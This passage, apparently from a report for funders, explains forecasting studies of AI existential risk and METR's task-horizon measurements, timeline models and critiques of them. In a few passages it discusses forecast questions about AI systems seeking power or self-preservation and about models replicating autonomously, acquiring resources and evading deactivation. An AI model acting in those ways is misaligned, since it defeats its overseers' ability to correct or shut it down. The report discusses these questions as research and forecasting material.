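Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited how governments and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release rather than the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why their forecasts stayed so far apart.

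Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, then asked them to spend about an hour on four more detailed questions. The table gives median scores for some of the questions that would resolve by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group, % of maximum | Sceptics, % of maximum |
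|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 0.29 | 0.00 |
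| AI alone writes published review articles and top-ten apps | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each group's best question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. This may be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen something important. But the question doesn't help a funder much, because it doesn't specify what the colleague saw, which is what a funder could pay to measure.

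The low scores for ordinary capabilities and economic effects matter more to benchmark funders. Many people argue about AI in these terms, but most participants would not have changed their forecasts of catastrophe if US growth had reached 4%. They pointed out that growth had reached that level in the late 1990s, and they disagreed about whether AI-driven growth would be a good or a bad sign.

A question can score zero even when other questions on the same subject are informative. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would seek power or self-preservation as a means to other goals. But a question about whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of such behaviour scored zero at the median in both groups. Some participants thought the behaviour would be easy to demonstrate, or expected it anyway. The METR question was on a similar subject and scored much higher.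 The Forecasting Research Institute also suggested that, as better benchmarks appeared, forecasts of when AI would reach them might be better cruxes than any in the study.

The scores also do not show whether an event would be good or bad in itself, because most participants seem to have considered everything they could infer from it, including why it had happened. For instance, a forecaster might expect a set of AI regulations to reduce the risk but still become more worried on hearing that governments had passed them, because something alarming had probably prompted the governments to act.

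### The question about METR

The near-term question about METR (then called ARC Evals) came closest to informing both groups. It was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a project with similar objectives would conclude that the most advanced models could devise effective ways of replicating autonomously, acquire resources effectively, and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

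Rosenberg and colleagues calculated a crux's value of discrimination to estimate whether resolving it would bring two people's forecasts closer together. They measured disagreement by adding up how much each person would gain, under a logarithmic scoring rule, from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. This equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two forecasts in both directions. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the crux resolves, so a negative value means the two people should expect to end up further apart.

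They did this for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the METR question, the pair with the median percentage score had the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast after a positive finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
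| Forecast if there is none by 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The method combines their two probabilities of a positive finding into one, 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, which is 1 point (4.6%) smaller than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%, which is the basis for the study's headline that a top crux would close about 5% of the gap.

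A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, as happened with the invented sceptic and worried colleague who saw the same benchmark result. The gap narrows only if nobody finds these abilities, because Yael then becomes less worried. Yael puts the chance of a positive finding at 31.5%, and by that estimate she has no reason to expect the METR question to bring them closer together. The expected gap after 2030 is still 22.7 points, because the average of her possible future forecasts has to equal her present one and Blake's forecast hardly moves. All of the expected narrowing comes from giving some weight to Blake's lower estimate of the chance of a positive finding.

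The METR question, in its ten-minute or its one-hour version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. For many others it would make no difference, and a few would end up disagreeing more. Some concerned participants would have found a positive result reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

The question remains open until the end of 2030, and its wording would allow evaluators to agree about what a model had done but disagree about whether it met the criterion. It might be enough for a model to evade deactivation by renting servers from several cloud companies, with the remaining copies replacing any that went down. Or the model might have to break into secured private computing centres, which would be far harder for one that needs specialised hardware. One concerned participant said that their forecast varied "massively" with what the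 criterion required. A sceptic objected that a model might only just have the three abilities, and that having them in principle was different from using them.

The scores also appear unstable. The ten-minute and one-hour versions of the METR question differed only slightly in wording. The sceptics' median score was 0.05% of the maximum on the first and 0.90% on the second, 18 times as high. The concerned group's median probability of a positive finding was 40% on the first and 25% on the second. A funder who relied on the ten-minute version would have concluded that METR's work was of almost no interest to sceptics.

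### Interviewing experts to find better questions

In a separate project, the institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for an hour each to find more informative questions (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Interviewers asked each person for a few events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewees arranged these events in a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of what comes after it. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

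The team turned the answers into 75 questions with rules for resolving each one. Eight superforecasters who had been sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. Seven of them later scored popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets in the same way. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). Among those resolving after 2030, the interview questions were 11 times as informative on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

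The comparison gave the interview questions an advantage. McCaslin and colleagues chose the platform questions for their popularity, and some had little to do with extinction, such as those about AI-made films and chess. Most of the interview questions had already passed a screening that used ratings from the same eight people. The result therefore shows that asking for informative questions works better than choosing popular ones, which is useful but unsurprising.

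The top score, 6.34% of the maximum, went to a question about whether, by 2050, AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively. The second-highest, 3.55%, went to a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. Most of that second score came from one of the eight forecasters, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their underlying forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That forecaster's score was 25% of their maximum, while the other seven forecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%.

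Without that one answer, the interview questions for 2030 would still have been about six times as informative as the platform questions. But McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two individual questions in the main survey, so the ranking is a weak basis for choosing among them.

The screening has lessons for funders, who often have to judge proposals quickly. Superforecasters' one-minute answers were fairly similar to their later ones, although the question that eventually ranked first had failed the screening, and the team restored it only for a later survey. Guesses about other people's views were much less reliable. Five of the team's colleagues and collaborators, who knew the concerned experts well, tried to predict which questions those experts would find informative. For questions resolving by 2030, their ratings had a strong negative correlation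 with the experts' own scores. The experts' second-best question for 2030 was one the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list. Only 11 experts took part, each answering a few questions, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. Still, a grant-maker guessing which benchmark would persuade outside experts is in much the same position as those colleagues, and would do better to ask the experts.

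The experts also learned much more from questions about the distant future. Those resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for 2030. The most informative, at 14.7%, was whether there would still be no AI system by 2070 that was both highly capable and apparently aligned. An answer in 2070 will come too late for almost any decision people face now, so a funder who chose questions by forecasting value alone could end up with results that nobody can use.

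McCaslin and colleagues also tried to measure the combined value of several cruxes, which the adversarial collaboration had not done. They asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. The average forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times its original level if all four events happened and 0.3 times that level if none did. Asking about combinations accounts for overlap between results, but each extra question doubles the number of combinations, so the method soon becomes impractical.

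### Using market prices

Both studies relied on people to predict how their own beliefs would change. Dai and colleagues instead scored language models' cruxes by changes in prediction-market prices. Karger also co-wrote that study, and Coefficient Giving paid for it.

The cruxes from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, and those from the worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 0.009 bits. Times chosen at random scored 0.007 bits, and choosing the best hour in each market with hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits. For comparison, the 80% test in the hazard example provided 0.24 bits. The correlation between these scores and general capability is based on only eight models, whose averages were all within 0.007 bits of one another. Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 were significantly better than random timing, and Dai and colleagues did not correct their tests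 for the number of models.

A price that moves when a crux resolves may have moved for some other reason. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so price movements add to the score whatever causes them. This is why random times score 0.007 bits, nearly half the best model's score. A model could also do well by choosing dates on which a lot of news was due, even if traders learned nothing from the answers to its questions.

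Markets can also react before a crux resolves. One market was about whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits when they arrested two. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was almost the same, but it required a suspect to be charged as well as arrested. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted to the arrests, so that crux scored only 0.002 bits.

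Dai and colleagues partly checked for these problems by giving three other models the answers to the cruxes and asking them to forecast the markets' outcomes. The answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes reduced the average squared error of these forecasts from 0.198 to 0.176. The answers to GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, although GPT-5.4 had scored nearly as well on price movements. Many of its high-scoring cruxes were about public statements, which can coincide with a price movement without providing much evidence about the eventual outcome.

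Measuring the effect of an AI benchmark this way would be harder still. Developers often publish scores on the day they release a model, when traders also learn its price, read its safety report and start using it. If a market on AI progress moved that day, no one could tell from the movement how much the benchmark had contributed.

### Predicted and actual changes of mind

It is too early to know whether people will change their minds as much as they predicted, because most of the questions do not resolve until 2030 or later. But between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of seven superforecasters in the conditional-trees study roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. On the measure used for the cruxes, the two changes were 32% and 51% of the maximum, or 12% averaged over all seven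 people. The best question in the study, which runs until 2050, was expected to provide about 6%.

McCaslin and colleagues thought the changes might have come from recent events or from the exercise of thinking through the 16 scenarios. If recent events caused them, the cruxes missed much of what changes these forecasters' minds. If the exercise did, the forecasters' stated beliefs are so unstable that small differences between cruxes mean little. With seven people, either explanation is possible, and very low probabilities make the problem worse, because going from 0.1% to 0.4% takes only a slight change in judgement but counts as a large amount of information.

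The choice of ultimate question also affects the results. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being. The median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group, so much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come and whether it would amount to extinction. A crux that is of little use for forecasting extinction by 2100 might be more useful for another question.

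Few decisions depend on the exact probability of extinction by 2100. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. For a policymaker who agreed, a measurement that only moved the forecast within that range would have no decision value, even if it scored well as a crux.

The same arithmetic works for nearer outcomes. A funder could choose a question that a company board or a minister will face within two or three years, such as whether a certain kind of model will make a serious cyberattack much easier, and ask those people for the three probabilities before paying for a test. The forecasts would probably be less extreme, and the funder could soon compare the predicted changes of mind with the real ones. The funder would also need to ask each person at what probability they would act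 differently, a question that none of the three studies included.

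## METR's task-length trend and forecasts of AI timelines

METR produces one of the measurements that AI forecasters use most, and its future findings were the best crux for many pairs in the adversarial collaboration. Since March 2025, it has measured a model's ability by its task horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates in a graph. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the graph the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. An engineer at Google DeepMind described it as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

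### How METR measures a task horizon

Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so studying progress over many years means combining tests whose scores aren't comparable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) puts very different tasks on one scale by measuring how long people take to complete them. Thomas Kwa and Ben West led the project, which covered models from GPT-2 (2019) to those of early 2025.

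The first version had 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. David Rein, another of the paper's authors, described some of them in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Picking the file most likely to contain a password takes people a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest tasks is to repair a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled. Tasks of that kind take a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

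METR pays people with relevant expertise to do the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate, and leaves out the failures. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Each AI model then tries each task several times, typically eight, and either passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

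probability of success = 1 ÷ [ 1 + (t ÷ h)^β ]

In this formula t is the time the task takes people, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 should complete about 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only six minutes. These times are how long the tasks would take a person. The model usually finishes much faster, so they don't measure how long it can work by itself.

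In March 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 56 minutes (95% confidence interval 28 to 94 minutes). The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, it would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in about 2030. In its announcement of the paper, METR added that AI systems could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

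### Readings since March 2025

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
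| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Every new estimate in the table falls within the old interval, but the estimate for the older model fell and those for the newer models rose. Changing the tasks therefore made progress look faster, although the models were the same. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

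The doubling time since 2019 as a whole was still 196 days, so a forecaster has to choose which period's trend to extrapolate. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires about 7.4 doublings, which would take about four years at 196 days per doubling but less than two years at 89 days.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow and so raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing it lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are somewhat too high. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for this estimate and quotes Rein's warning that METR really meant it when it called the measurement extremely noisy. In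 May METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours and said that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

METR's next major update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

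The models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why the longest readings are the least certain

A test can measure a model's time horizon only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of such tasks. None of its tasks took longer than 30 hours, and people had completed only five of the 31 longest under timed conditions, so the times for the rest were estimates.

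Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Rein thought the timed attempts for the main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, one attempt at each of ten month-long tasks would cost $167,000, and some of those attempts would fail.

When a model passes nearly every task, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's results. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length, and there are too few long tasks to correct the estimate.

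The other choices METR tried also reduced the figure:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Rough adjustment for errors in task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The adjustment for errors in task length is very uncertain, and METR warned readers not to rely on it, but the errors themselves are large. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than they appear, because a task is more likely to top the list if its length was overestimated.

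Two later re-analyses suggest that the trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The re-analysis did not test the effect of METR possibly having given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

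Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying a task's human completion time by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. His fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4's release in 2023 and the end of 2024. Some of the fast growth in that period may therefore be a result of measuring difficulty in human time, in which case the growth since then is more impressive than it looks.

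An error in the estimate of the present horizon changes a forecast relatively little. If the horizon doubles every four months, overstating it by a factor of two makes the forecast date four months earlier. Even the difference between 5 and 66 hours moves the date by only about 15 months. Forecasts of when AI will automate coding or research can differ by decades, so most of that difference must come from other sources.

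### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an automated coder, an AI system that can take over the coding work at an AI company. Its model is complicated, but a simplified version needs only four inputs. H is the present horizon, D is the time the next doubling will take, R is the horizon that an automated coder would require, and r is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. The number of doublings still needed is

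n = log₂(R ÷ H)

and the waiting time is

T = D × n if r = 1

T = D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) otherwise

Suppose that H is 12 hours, roughly METR's figure for Opus 4.6, and D is four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours. The waiting times, counted from February 2026, are then:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Automated coder needs 1 year | Automated coder needs 3 years |
|---|---|---|
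| Takes 10% less time | 22 months | 24 months |
| Takes the same time | 30 months | 36 months |
| Takes 10% more time | 41 months | 54 months |

METR measures H directly and estimates D from the trend. It has much less evidence about r, and its tests were not designed to find R. Yet in this example, changing r by a tenth in either direction moves the date by 8 to 18 months, and larger changes move it much further. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so it passes R by then however large R is.

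One reason to expect some such acceleration is that a system that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. But nobody knows when the acceleration would begin. In a note on the work's limits, one of the METR paper's main authors pointed out that the corresponding setting in the AI Futures model can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

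*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, updated the project's forecasts in April 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group now put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. But Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

Cutting R by a factor of three removes about 1.6 doublings. In the simplified model, this shortens the timeline by 3 months if growth is speeding up, 6 if it is steady and 13 if it is slowing down. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, and he gives more weight than many forecasters to growth speeding up, so the new assumption probably accounts for less than half of the change. The rest would come from new data and whatever else he changed. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, which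 fits this estimate if he did not change his own requirement.

New evidence can also change an assumption, so the division is not clean. Someone who sees agents with 12-hour horizons doing more of a programmer's job than expected may reasonably conclude that requiring three years was too strict. That evidence would come from watching people use the agents, not from measuring the horizon again. METR's author suggested recording how long people spend instructing an AI system, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. A funder who wanted to narrow this forecast might learn more from such a study than from a more precise estimate of the horizon.

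### Why forecasters drew different conclusions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, lengthened his timelines in 2025 even though he thought the trend had sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. But at the start of the year he had thought much faster progress was plausible, perhaps a horizon of eight hours by the time GPT-5 came out. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours.

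Greenblatt therefore lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. On the measure used for cruxes, the 2029 change amounts to 0.043 bits, or about 5% of the uncertainty in his earlier forecast. The best questions in the adversarial collaboration were expected to provide about 2%, although he was responding to a year of AI progress that included more than METR's results.

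He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days from then on, reaching one week in mid-2027 and two weeks around the start of 2028. If the November 2026 reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, AI reached the one-week horizon most of a year earlier.

Greenblatt also explained where he and Kokotajlo disagreed. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that accelerating growth would make doublings average twice as fast as he expected over the period before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He thought Kokotajlo would say about 35%. He also expected research engineering to be fully automated about two years after that milestone. The two could agree on every METR measurement so far and still disagree about the chance of faster doublings and the length of that gap.

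Another forecaster took the January revision as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive soon. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.5 months and said this pace suggested a median of three years to AGI. The forecaster still expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep increasing the computing power spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) so quickly. Commenters noticed that the 80% horizon had grown more steadily than the 50% horizon and suspected that noise had inflated some of the latest 50% figures. METR's analysis later suggested the same.

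The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was far more conservative. In April and May 2026, the panel's experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still give a late date for AGI if they think most occupations need abilities that the benchmarks don't test.

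The Metaculus median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between November 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028, even though METR's revision shortened the measured doubling time in the same period. One possible explanation is that the question requires a single system to pass several fixed tests, including a Turing test and an old video game. Progress on long software tasks has little bearing on whether anyone will build and enter such a system. The Metaculus median for the more demanding "first general AI system" was October 2032.

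The same trend shifted people's forecasts in different directions, partly because some had expected more progress and partly because they were forecasting different things. People could also disagree widely about the later steps of the argument, from a time horizon to an automated coder and from there to AGI.

METR published a different kind of evidence on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This finding is relevant to r, the input that horizon readings leave most uncertain, because each doubling would take less time if AI sped up AI research.

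The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. He moved only a little because he had expected something like it. METR's team, by contrast, had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. However, Anthropic had METR remove some of the key evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. Economists have also argued that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

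### What the tasks leave out

METR's author listed many limits to what the horizon means. The figures apply mostly to software and research, and horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas most work that takes months requires collaboration. OpenAI found on a different benchmark, made up of freelance software jobs, that a job's price did not correlate with models' success, although price ought to reflect how long a job takes.

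An AI with a 50% horizon of one day fails about half of the tasks that take a person a day, so people can't necessarily hand over a day's work to it. Some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 80% horizons he inferred from general capability scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

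Some of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the subject might be up to ten times faster. Correcting fully for that would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and he compared it with an extrapolation because METR had not measured those systems on the same work.

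A constant gap between the benchmark and real-world horizons would only delay the forecasts. If the gap stayed at 33 times and the horizons doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the doubling time from METR's tasks is the wrong one to use in a forecast about AI research. June to October is a short period, but companies could keep publishing the same data. Learning whether the slower growth continues would matter more to the AI Futures model than measuring the benchmark horizon more precisely.

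*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) objects more broadly, questioning whether time is a common measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it means little to say that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Tasks that a program can score are also the easiest for developers to train models on. The paper argues that forecasts built on such measures had been much better at getting people to talk about them than at reducing ignorance, and had spread confidence that the evidence did not justify. *AI 2027*, for example, had reached millions of people, including the US Vice President.

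Several readers replied that a regularity can be useful before anyone has a theory of it. Researchers relied on scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data, without knowing why the laws held. One of METR's authors pointed to the paper's tests on messier tasks and on other data. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks, but the trend was similar. The critics answered that even METR's messiest tasks were much tidier than the work that matters. One commenter concluded that the research justified slightly more confidence that horizons predict anything, but was almost no help in predicting when AI would be able to invent new science or take over the world.

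Since that exchange, the horizon has kept doubling about every four months, into late 2026. This supports those who called the trend a useful regularity, at least for the kind of task METR measures. It doesn't show whether seeing the graph makes people overconfident. To find out, someone would have to collect forecasts made with and without the graph and check which were more accurate, and whether people who had seen it became too sure of themselves. Such overconfidence could lead to bad decisions, as it did for the funder who counted one test result twice.

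### Did the graph speed up AI?

Investors have used the trend as a reason to back AI agents. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture-capital firm Sequoia wrote that the performance of long-horizon agents was the exponential curve most worth betting on. They cited METR's seven-month doubling time and projected that agents would reliably complete tasks that take human experts a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

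A critic who had written one of METR's tasks argued that publishing the graph probably does more harm than good, because AI companies and investors can act on it more easily than the public, who already have some idea of what AI can do from using it. The critic compared the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that the law had become partly self-fulfilling, because each company invested enough to keep up with the curve for fear of falling behind. If the same is true of METR's graph, it could speed up AI development even if no developer trained on METR's tasks or aimed for a particular horizon. The critic was unsure about the overall effect and thought governments might be drawing good conclusions from the graph.

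One reply was that every model on the original graph came out before METR published it, so publication can't have caused the trend up to then. The faster trend also predates the graph. Rein recalled that West's first version, in December 2024, used only that year's models and already showed a doubling time of four months. Later estimates give about the same rate, so there is no sign that progress jumped after March 2025.

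But we can't use this evidence to determine whether the comparison with Moore's law holds. A self-fulfilling trend would keep progress on the old line when it might otherwise have slowed, and the line would look just as straight if the graph had no influence.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, thought the project's overall impact was still highly positive. The researcher argued that companies already believed AI might soon improve itself and were aiming for this, while the public did not know. If the main effect were more investment, the researcher reasoned, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents and setting a 16-hour time horizon as a target in their plans, and customers would be choosing products by their time horizons. METR had also tried to limit competition by keeping many tasks private, not publishing a leaderboard and not colouring the graph by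 company. Someone at a leading developer added that the company cared about long tasks for its own reasons, unrelated to METR's benchmark.

Both people had a stake in the answer, and outsiders would rarely see the signs that the METR researcher listed. Still, developers would probably have pursued longer tasks without the graph, because customers will pay for agents that can do more work. The graph may have had more influence on investors, who have less information of their own, but it was not their only evidence that progress sped up in early 2024. A general capability index from the research group Epoch AI also showed this.

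The benefits are just as hard to establish. METR wants to warn people before AI starts to speed up its own development, and Rein said a 40-hour horizon was roughly where METR would become much more concerned. By November 2026 the best models had apparently reached it. But Rein had become less sure of the threshold after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers, and he did not describe any action that a government or company would take once models reached it. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured horizons for cyberattacks, which may be easier to connect to a specific safeguard.

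Sequoia's article doesn't show whether the firm would have invested less without the graph, but better evidence is available in principle. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that METR measures some models well after their release and skips others. Researchers could therefore separate investors' reaction to a new model from their reaction to its horizon. If investors committed more money just after METR published an unexpectedly long horizon, and not when the model came out, that would suggest the measurement had influenced them. Investment memos would be stronger evidence if they recorded how much a firm had planned to spend before it saw the result.

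The clearest evidence that METR's trend influenced training choices would be an internal plan with a target time horizon. Without one, researchers could check whether models improved faster after March 2025 on tasks like METR's than on equally difficult tasks that no prominent benchmark covers.

METR made one such check by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. The difference came almost entirely from research-engineering tasks, including four on which Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0% to 50% and Opus 4.6 had rates of 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. This is some evidence against direct training on METR's tasks, but a developer could still have built similar tasks because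 the graph had made such tasks important.

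## Trials of whether AI speeds up software developers

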